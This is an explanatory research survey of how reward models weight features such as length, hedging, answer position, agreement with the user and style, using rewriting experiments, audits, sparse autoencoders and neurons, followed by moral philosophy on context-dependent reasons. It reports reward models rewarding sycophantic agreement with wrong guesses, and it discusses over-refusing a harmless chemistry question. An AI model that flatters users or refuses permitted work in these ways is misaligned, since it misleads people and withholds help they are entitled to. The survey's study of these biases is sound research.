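In the toy example, lengthening a short answer adds 0.5 points to its score whether or not the answer is correct. A researcher who measures this counterfactual effect doesn't need to record or even consider correctness, as long as the edit doesn't change it. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can get even the direction of the effect wrong. If the coefficient for length were −0.5, long answers would still score 0.7 points more on average because they are more often correct.

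Researchers usually change one feature of a real response by having a language model rewrite it, with an instruction such as "express negative sentiment and change nothing else". The model often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had told it to change. Their solution is to rewrite every response twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other.

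They tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to those that started with a vowel, a feature that should not matter. The scores for one review were as follows:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | none | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | none | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The two rewrites have the same score, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero, which is correct. Over the whole set of reviews, the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

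Reber and colleagues prove that averaging these differences gives the correct effect under two conditions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Second, their effect on the score must not depend on whether the review has the feature, so a typo must lower the score by the same amount in a review that starts with a vowel as in one that doesn't.

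When they applied the method to several leading reward models of the time, simple averages gave much larger effects for length than double rewrites did. They conclude that much of what people had called length bias may be an artefact of comparing averages. However, length may not fully meet the first condition, because language models tend to add details when they lengthen an answer and remove them when they shorten it, so these changes do not cancel. The estimate then includes the effect of the details as well as that of the extra words.

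Careful instructions can hold some features fixed while another varies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses two instructions to vary how vague a response is without varying its length. The first produces a broad overview that mentions many aspects without detail, and the second makes the overview concrete again by going deeper into one aspect while keeping roughly the same length.

Rewriting can also test explanations that nobody specified in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed a language model two responses to the same prompt and asked it to propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. They then added each feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first change raised the score and the second lowered it. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's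 explanations passed both tests. Smaller language models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Some failures may come from poor rewrites, but a plausible explanation of a score is not reliable until someone has tested it.

### Scoring every one-word reply

Regression and rewriting both start from a proposed feature. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks every token in a reward model's vocabulary by its score as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which can reveal preferences that no one thought to look for. The paper covers ten public reward models, with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens for those based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

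This is the earlier study in which "Freedom" scored highest for one model and "Love" for another from the same developer. The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based one. Words for minority groups, including "homosexuals", were also among the lowest-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses in training data, so reward models learn to penalise the words themselves.

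They compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items (things, people or concepts) they rank higher. The models' rankings of about 7,500 items had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. "Universe" was first for the website's users but 320th on average for the models, and "Black people" was about 200th for the users but 6,591st for the models. The comparison is imperfect because the users are not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a somewhat different question.

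The ranking for the worst thing ever was not simply the reverse of the ranking for the best, because noncommittal replies such as "depends" scored well in both and many other tokens scored badly in both. More common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative a word is, this tendency was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst" prompt, five for "greatest" and two for "best".

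An exhaustive search is possible only for very short replies, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 2 quadrillion three-token sequences. For longer replies, Christian and colleagues used a guided search, which requires the network's gradients as well as its scores. One-word replies are unlike most of the responses that a reward model is trained on. A very low score for a word on its own is a good reason to test that word in full answers, but it doesn't show how much the word would lower their scores.

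### An audit of five reward models

By 2024, several groups had reported that reward models favour long answers, and developers began to curate their training data to prevent this. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length and other features still had undue influence on the scores of four recent reward models and an older one from OpenAssistant, built on the language model DeBERTa. Three of the recent models came from the company Skywork, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fourth from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). Most of the tests used questions with known answers from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, so the researchers could check whether a feature led a model to score a wrong answer above a correct one.

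For length, they used school mathematics problems. They collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the correlation between each model's scores and response length on a separate, broader set of responses from RewardBench 2.

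| Reward model | Original correct solution | Expanded correct solution | Change (points) | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |

The old model performed no better than chance on the original solutions but heavily favoured the expanded ones. The newer models have the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues attribute to efforts to remove the earlier bias toward length. The expanded solutions came from single rewrites, so the drop in accuracy may partly reflect repetition or clumsy wording rather than length itself.

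Length correlates positively with score for all five models, but this doesn't show that they all reward length. Longer responses can score higher on average because they are better in other ways, as in the toy example with a negative coefficient. The two tests also used different kinds of questions, and length may affect scores differently for each kind.

Another reason is that correlations across many prompts mix differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts have both longer answers and higher scores than others, but this doesn't affect how a model ranks the answers to any one prompt. Fein and colleagues also scored 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts. The correlation between score and length had an average size of 0.32 across the five models when they pooled all the answers, but only 0.10 when they calculated it separately for each prompt.

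### When length is a good reason

A reward model shouldn't ignore length altogether. A longer explanation can cover more of what the user needs to know, and a user who asks for a detailed report may reasonably be unhappy with two sentences. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as partly informative because it can reflect how comprehensive an answer is, but it can also reflect how much the answer hedges or flatters.

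They call a feature spurious if it adds no information about a response's true quality once we know the prompt and the other features on the list. So whether length is spurious depends on what else is on the list. If nothing on the list measures content, length will probably count as relevant, because longer answers tend to contain more information. Length may be spurious if the list includes a good measure of how fully each answer covers the question.

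This suggests two counterfactual tests. Adding useful information lengthens an answer and should usually raise its score, while adding words without information should not raise it and could reasonably lower it a little, because padding wastes the reader's time. Fein and colleagues therefore required only that length make no difference to the score when correctness is held fixed, and in particular that it not cause a wrong answer to beat a correct one. A model that slightly penalised wordiness would fail the first requirement but would rarely score a wrong answer above a correct one. The newer models did so often enough to lose between 7 and 25 points of accuracy.

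### Hedging, answer position and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues measured the effect of hedging by comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer while leaving the wrong one direct reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer models. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

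The models usually scored direct answers above hedged ones even when both were wrong. AllenAI's model was an exception on one dataset, where it favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, then measured how well the confidence level that scored highest correlated with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation ranged from almost zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the confidence a model rewarded was at best a weak guide to whether it could identify the right answer.

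The order in which a question lists its options also affected the scores. In one test, the researchers wrote the options into the question as an ordinary sentence and put the correct one either first or last, without changing the responses. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the change in order shifted accuracy by 24 points on mathematics but by less than 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. DeBERTa generally did better when the correct option came last, and the other models when it came first. In a multiple-choice format, the position of the correct answer affected all five models, but by very different amounts.

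To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added the user's own guess to the question. They used only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a guess, since deferring to the user might otherwise be reasonable. When the guess was wrong, the models agreed with it between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. AllenAI's model agreed with 58% of wrong guesses and 99.6% of correct ones. These tests cover only agreement about facts, not flattery or approval of a user's behaviour.

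### Model-specific style

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of particular language models. They measured resemblance to a language model m as

style match = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under nine other models.

Subtracting the median corrects for text that is easy for every language model to predict. A positive value means the text is unusually likely under m in particular. The researchers calculated this value for ten language models and 4,800 responses to real user requests, then correlated it with the reward models' scores.

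The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were considerably stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Even the two Llama-based models' scores correlated more strongly with the style of Qwen2.5-7B than with that of Llama 3.1, so a preference for their own base model can't fully explain the pattern. Unlike the tests of length and hedging, this test didn't alter any responses, so the correlations could also exist because text typical of Qwen2.5-7B was better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

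More conventional aspects of style cause errors in other reward models too. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses human votes on chatbot answers to build a test of pairs in which style and the human preference conflict. Before any correction, five public reward models agreed with the human choice in 20% to 51% of these pairs, and in 33% on average, when guessing would give 50%. These models therefore often follow style when it conflicts with the human choice, but the test doesn't measure how often they would be wrong on ordinary pairs, where people tend to choose the answer in the style they usually like.

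## Finding the weights inside the network

The methods described so far work only if the researcher proposes a feature to test or the replies are very short. A researcher with access to a reward model's hidden states can instead start from the features the network encodes and check which ones affect the score. This may reveal a feature nobody would have thought to test, and it can show in which layer the feature begins to affect the score.

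### Switching off a feature

The researcher first records the reward model's hidden states at one layer for a large collection of texts, then trains a sparse autoencoder on them. For each state x, this gives

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its fixed direction in the hidden state. After labeling the features, the researcher switches one off by replacing x with x − zᵢdᵢ, lets the remaining layers run on the edited state and records the change in the score.

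Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation lowers the score by 0.4. Switching the feature off then raises the score by 1.2. In the last layer, the rate of 0.4 follows directly from the value head's coefficients. In an earlier layer, the rate may change as the activation falls from 3 to zero, because later layers transform the edited state nonlinearly. The only sure way to find the effect there is to run the rest of the network again.

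Doing this for every feature is expensive when there are tens of thousands of them. A cheaper method, attribution patching, uses the gradient of the score, which gives the rate for every feature at once:

effect of switching off feature i ≈ −zᵢ × (gradient of the score · dᵢ).

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* used this approximation to reduce 32,000 features to the 300 that seemed most important, then switched off those 300 one at a time. Testing all 32,000 directly would have taken about 100 times as much computation.

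### An early study of a preference model

The study that found the "I don't know" feature described earlier examined a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The researcher used separate autoencoders for six layers and searched for features in the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

Several of the features had little to do with the quality of an answer. Some were active on parts of web addresses and lowered the score so much that made-up addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Others were active when a response contained "No problem!" after a "Thank you". Adding both phrases to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. A statement that the user was right and the assistant wrong also raised the score for all four factual questions the researcher tried.

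A reader of the post traced the penalty for web addresses to the training data. In 940 pairs, only the rejected response contained an address beginning with "https://", and in 199 pairs only the chosen response did. The reward model had apparently learned a rule that predicts most of these choices and gets the rest wrong.

Switching off the features usually removed only part of a difference in score. Much of the penalty remained with the five most important web-address features off. The method worked better for repetition, where one feature was active on repeated text and another on the punctuation after it. Switching off both removed most of the penalty for some of the repetitive responses. A single property of a text may therefore be split between several features, and measuring only one of them would underestimate the property's weight. The autoencoders worked worst in the later layers,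 closest to the score, where they reconstructed the hidden states poorly and found features that were harder to interpret.

Another reader asked whether the method was any better than looking through high-scoring responses, guessing what they had in common and testing the guess by editing. The study did not compare the two. Unintended changes are the main weakness of rewriting experiments, and the study's author replied that features can reveal them. For example, someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also remove the final full stop, and the activations would show this.

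### Testing features by corrupting the training data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related features and tested them by changing the training data instead of the hidden states. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on hidden states from three-quarters of the way through the network, using general text first and then the preference data.

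To find candidates, they calculated a contrast for each feature:

contrast = (C − R) / (C + R + constant),

where C is the feature's total activation on chosen responses and R its total on rejected ones. A contrast near 1 means that the feature is active almost only on chosen responses, and the constant prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest contrasts for their relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features that received a 5. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o's rating was identical to a human rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

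Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to give every training pair a safety score. The score is high if the chosen response activates the safe features much more, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected response does. If the features matter to what the reward model learns about safety, reversing the labels of the highest-scoring pairs should damage its judgments of safety and little else. They reversed 5% of the labels, trained new reward models and measured their accuracy on the safety and chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test. For comparison, they also reversed the labels of pairs chosen at random and of pairs chosen by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses.

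| Pairs with reversed labels | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5%, chosen by score gap | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

The feature-based choice reduced safety accuracy the most and did not reduce chat accuracy. Reversing even 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, reduced safety accuracy by 9 points in the smaller model and 8 in the larger. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on the preference data was important. When the same test on the smaller model used an autoencoder trained only on general text, accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

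The features were less useful for cleaning the data. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger. Removing random pairs raised it by 0.7 points in the smaller model and lowered it by 0.5 in the larger. Removing more than 4% of pairs by safety score gave smaller gains.

These results are good evidence that the features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. They are weaker evidence about the weight of any one feature, because Shi and colleagues did not switch features off in a trained reward model and record how its scores changed.

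### An adapter that adjusts named features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used an autoencoder to observe what preference training changes. They kept the parameters of two Gemma 2 language models fixed, one with 2 billion parameters and the other with 9 billion, and added a small network called an adapter at a single layer. The adapter reads the hidden state x and produces a list v with one number for each autoencoder feature. A positive number turns the feature up, a negative number turns it down, and zero, by far the most common value, leaves it alone. The new hidden state is

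x_new = x + v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + v₃d₃ + …

Everything the adapter learns is therefore an adjustment to features that have descriptions.

Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimization. SimPO scores a response as β times the average log-probability of its tokens, then applies the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. A language model used the descriptions of the autoencoder's features to sort them into "alignment" features (such as honesty, safety and ethics), "style" features (such as lists, punctuation and formatting), and the rest. The researchers then cancelled the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

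| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment changes cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style changes cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both cancelled | 5.45 | 4.10 |

They divided each increase by the number of features in the category and found that an average style feature mattered about 37 times as much as an average alignment feature in the 2B model and nearly 6 times as much in the 9B model. In total, cancelling the style changes in the 2B model undid 58% of the adapter's improvement, and cancelling the alignment changes undid 1%. In the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Cancelling both in the 9B model undid 45%, much more than the two figures combined, so the categories interact and neither has a separate weight that can simply be added to the other's.

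Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that could not change style features. The loss was 2.62 instead of 2.46 in the 9B model, and 3.90 instead of 2.58 in the 2B model. The larger model could therefore satisfy almost all of the preferences in other ways, even though its original adapter used style features when they were available. The new adapters also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 4 points in the 2B model and less than 1 point in the 9B model.

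The adapter may not have learned what ordinary preference training would teach the whole network. It made the models much worse at writing. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 35% before training to 0.2% with the adapter. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, whereas a version of the same model that others trained with SimPO in the usual way scored 78%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values because SimPO has no KL penalty. The large role of style is well established for these adapters and is a reasonable hypothesis for ordinary training on the same data.

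### Which layers matter

An autoencoder usually covers one layer, so researchers must choose which layer to study. Shi and colleagues chose a fixed depth, while Ferrao and colleagues tried several layers and kept one that gave a low loss with few changes. Researchers who correct finished reward models have found formatting features in shallow layers, but judging whether an answer is helpful probably takes more computation.

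Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared layers by transplanting hidden states between two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters: the pretrained version and the one that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Both versions read the same prompt and responses. Chaudhury replaced the pretrained model's hidden states at one layer with those of the other model, then measured the change in

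log-probability of the preferred response − log-probability of the rejected response.

Across 80 pairs of responses, transplants into the middle layers had the largest effects. At layer 9, a transplant that kept only four directions of variation in the hidden states had an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full transplant. Random noise had almost no effect. In a LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero, only layer 8 of the 16 had a non-zero coefficient.

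The evidence for a single decisive layer is weak. LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and neighbouring layers are likely to show similar differences between two models. The coefficient for layer 8 was also negative, so pairs with a larger difference between the models at that layer tended to gain less from the transplant. Transplants in the opposite direction, from the pretrained model into the instruction-following one, changed little. If the preferences depended on one middle layer, overwriting it should have weakened them.

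The two versions of Llama also differ in everything Meta trained after pretraining, so a transplant carries over the ability to follow instructions along with any preferences. Chaudhury acknowledges that one pair of models and part of one dataset may not be representative. The study is a reason to examine middle layers early in a search. However, it concerns a small language model with no value head, and a reward model's preferences could be spread differently across its layers.

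### A feature that marks complete answers

Researchers often choose features because they differ between good and bad responses, but this can produce an impressive result for the wrong reason. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. They trained an autoencoder on the hidden states that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced for 2,000 solutions, of which 1,000 had earned a high reward during reinforcement learning and 1,000 a low one.

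The silhouette score measures how well the features separate the two groups. It is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. For all 16,384 features together, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and projected them into a simpler space. A reader who saw only the second score might conclude that the network clearly represents good reasoning.

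Nagilla and colleagues then checked what else could distinguish the groups. A simple classifier given only the words and phrases in the solutions, not the hidden states, ranked a good solution above a bad one 83% of the time in cross-validation and 75% on held-out examples. A classifier given only the solution's length, whether the reasoning section had ended properly, and whether there was a boxed final answer achieved 70%, though this varied widely between subsets of the data. These features mostly marked whether a solution was complete. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

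They also tried an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. It did not separate the groups, even when they used only the 50 features that differed most between the groups (silhouette 0.02). They conclude that the 0.79 came from fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 examples. They did not train an autoencoder on unsorted solutions, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from sorting solutions by reward and how much came from training on mathematical solutions at all.

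The same problem could affect searches for the features that a reward model uses. Shi and colleagues also selected features by comparing good and bad responses, although they then tested their selection by retraining. They did not compare their selection with that of a simple text classifier, which might have picked out many of the same pairs by looking for refusals.

### Labels that fit part of a feature

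Even a feature with a large effect on the score can have a misleading label. The feature with the strongest contrast in *SAFER*, at 0.59, was at least 3.9 times as active on chosen responses as on rejected ones. GPT-4o described it as marking content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. More likely, the feature is active when a response discusses harm, including when it refuses a request or objects to a slur. If the label were literally correct, the people who labeled data for safety would have preferred harmful responses.

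Labels usually come from the texts on which a feature is most active, so they may not fit its weaker activations. One feature that Nagilla and colleagues examined was active on words such as "think", "formula" and "must", which suggests reasoning about a procedure, but it was also active on common function words. A label may also be too broad. In the forum discussion of the preference model, a reader pointed out that a feature labeled as a penalty for web addresses might be inactive in the pairs where people preferred the response with the address, in which case it would represent something more specific than its label.

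Errors in labels affect any result that groups features by label. Ferrao and colleagues compared their automatic sorting with human sorting using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and got values from 0.45 to 0.76. They report that style features remained more influential under pessimistic assumptions about these errors, but the exact ratios of 37 and 6 depend on the sorting.

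### Single neurons instead of autoencoder features

An autoencoder is a trained network that can miss features or fit them badly, so it would be simpler to interpret the original network's own units. Most layers of a language model contain an MLP, a component with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes an activation from the hidden state, multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result back to the hidden state. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

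Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the parts of a language model that cause an output can be traced as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can mean different things. Cammarata proposes, instead of superposition, that neurons branch out from one concept to related ones during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

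The percentage depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata notes that it changes with how weak activations are treated, since a neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still seem to have multiple meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI had rated only 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but the two percentages measure different things, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*.

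In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the hidden state. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on what activated the neuron did not mention "John". What a unit adds is especially important for finding a reward model's weights, because that is how the unit affects the score.

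Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that adding a neuron's output to the hidden state steers a language model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

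A disadvantage of studying neurons is that many are active at once in large models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that neurons are sparse enough to study directly. In one language model, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models of different sizes. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. The autoencoder in *SAFER* represents each hidden state with only 64 active features, but reconstructs the state imperfectly.

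These studies examined language models, but a similar analysis is possible for a reward model. A neuron's direct contribution to the score at the final token is its activation multiplied by a fixed number, apart from a rescaling that many networks apply before the last layer. A researcher could calculate that number from the neuron's output weights and the value head's coefficients, then rank the neurons behind a particular score without training an autoencoder. The ranking would omit any effect a neuron has through later layers, so the researcher would still need to switch neurons off to measure their full effects.

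## Whether a feature's weight depends on the situation

Refusing is right when someone asks how to poison a relative and wrong when a student asks for help with a chemistry exercise. A reward model that gave every refusal the same number of points would get one of these cases wrong, because a large bonus would favour refusing the student and a large penalty would favour helping the poisoner. The model needs either a weight for refusal that changes with the request or other features that capture why the two requests differ. Philosophers disagree about a similar question concerning moral reasons, and researchers have begun to test whether language models' judgments change with the situation when they should.

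### Holism about reasons

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues for holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or may be "even a reason on the other side" (quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it (at a party, say), a reason not to make it (at a funeral), or no reason at all. Refusing a request is another example if it counts in favour of a response to the poisoner and against a response to the student.

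Atomism, the opposing view, holds that a reason counts in the same direction wherever it occurs. Dancy attributes it to W. D. Ross, who in 1930 defended a list of duties such as gratitude. For Ross, the fact that an act expresses gratitude always counts in its favour, although a conflicting duty may be more important in a given case. Ross did not think exceptionless principles could settle what to do overall, so even an atomist can hold that the final verdict requires judgment about the case.

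Holism is a claim about what is possible, so some considerations may in fact count the same way in every case, as long as they could have counted differently. Dancy uses holism to support particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need, and philosophers have trained small neural networks to classify moral cases without giving them any principles. But holism does not rule out principles by itself. For example, "Refuse if the person intends to poison someone, and otherwise answer" is a principle, even though it makes the value of refusing depend on the situation.

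Weak particularism is an intermediate position, which holds that some considerations change direction between cases and others never do. Garrett Cullity discusses it in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*. Its defenders can't argue that all reasons vary, so they have to explain why some do.

### The additive fallacy

Features may also combine in ways that addition can't describe. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who, with the same motive, watches his cousin drown. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Arguments of this kind assume that each factor makes a separate contribution and that an act's moral status is the sum of these contributions. Kagan (1988) attacks this assumption in *The additive fallacy*. Without it, a factor that makes no difference in one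 pair of cases might make a large difference in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two of Kagan's objections. One is that we can find another pair of cases, also identical except that one is a killing and the other a letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If both pairs supported general conclusions, killing would be both worse and not worse than letting die. In the other objection, Kagan asks why the contributions should be added rather than, for example, multiplied.

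Multiplication can reverse the effect of a feature. Suppose that the value of an answer is

value = detail × purpose,

where purpose is 1 for the chemistry exercise and −1 for the poisoning. Raising the level of detail from 1 to 3 adds 2 points for the student's answer and subtracts 2 from the poisoner's. Someone who compared only answers to students would conclude that detail makes an answer better.

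Researchers who measure counterfactual effects run the same risk if they test only one kind of prompt. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, for example, the order of the options affected one reward model's accuracy far more on mathematics than on general academic questions.

G. E. Moore argued more broadly in 1903 that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use alone.

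### Can a finer description restore constant weights?

Generalists, who believe that morality is best understood through principles, can reply that "refusing" is too coarse a feature. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. Refusing matters because of what it prevents and what it costs, so we could write

value of refusing = 3 × harm prevented − 1 × help withheld.

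Refusing the poisoner has a value of 3 if it prevents one unit of harm and withholds no legitimate help. Refusing the student has a value of −1 if it prevents no harm and withholds one unit of help. The value changes sign even though both coefficients stay the same. Crisp also argues that some considerations are hard to see as variable, such as the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being.

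A holist can challenge the finer features too. A teacher may withhold help because the student will learn more by struggling with the exercise, so withholding help doesn't always count against an action. The generalist can then replace "help withheld" with "learning lost", and the holist can look for an exception to that.

Most generalists and particularists accept supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. A rule that assigned a verdict to a complete description of a situation would therefore have no exceptions. But the two sides generally agree that such a rule would not be a moral principle, because it would include many irrelevant facts and would not explain the verdict. They disagree about whether a rule can be short and explanatory and still have no exceptions.

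A neural network could use thousands of features, so it may not need a short list to make good judgments, but people who want to inspect or change the weight it gives each feature do. If a few features, such as harm and help, have constant weights, a developer can check each one. But if every weight depends on many details of the situation, a weight measured in one case is a poor guide to the weight in another.

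### What a person finds salient

Weighing features well is of little use to someone who overlooks the important ones. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, argue that a person's character shows partly in what they find salient, meaning what draws their attention involuntarily. In one of their examples, Tim, a white man, is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. A taxi passes them and stops for Tim, who is relieved and gets in. If the discrimination isn't salient to Tim, this suggests a lack of concern. It would be worse if he noticed and didn't care.

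The most salient feature of a situation may not be the most important one. Most people would think much worse of someone who watched a child drown than of someone who did not donate to famine relief. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell attribute this to salience. A child drowning in front of us is so hard to ignore that only a person with very little concern for others would do nothing, whereas ordinary good people often fail to think about distant suffering. They do not claim that the drowning child's life matters more, and on their account the two failures could be equally wrong while revealing different things about character.

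People can also correct for what they find salient. According to Chappell and Yetter-Chappell, a good friend of an aspiring actor will notice the actor's talents more readily than the weaknesses. If a lot depended on an accurate forecast, the friend could still review the evidence and conclude that success was unlikely. A test may measure either the initial impression or the considered judgment.

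In the chemistry exercise, a reward model might react more strongly to the word "cyanide" than to the fact that the question is homework. It would then favour refusal even if it gave reasonable weight to preventing harm. Changing that weight would not solve the problem, because the model would still be treating a harmless request as harmful.

### Fixed coefficients can produce variable weights

The value head of an ordinary reward model uses the same coefficients for every prompt and adds up the results. This looks like the assumption that Kagan criticised, but the numbers it adds come from layers that have already processed the prompt and response together. Suppose that one position in the hidden state is 1 only when a response refuses a dangerous request, and another is 1 only when a response refuses a harmless one:

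score = 2 × refuses dangerous request − 2 × refuses harmless request.

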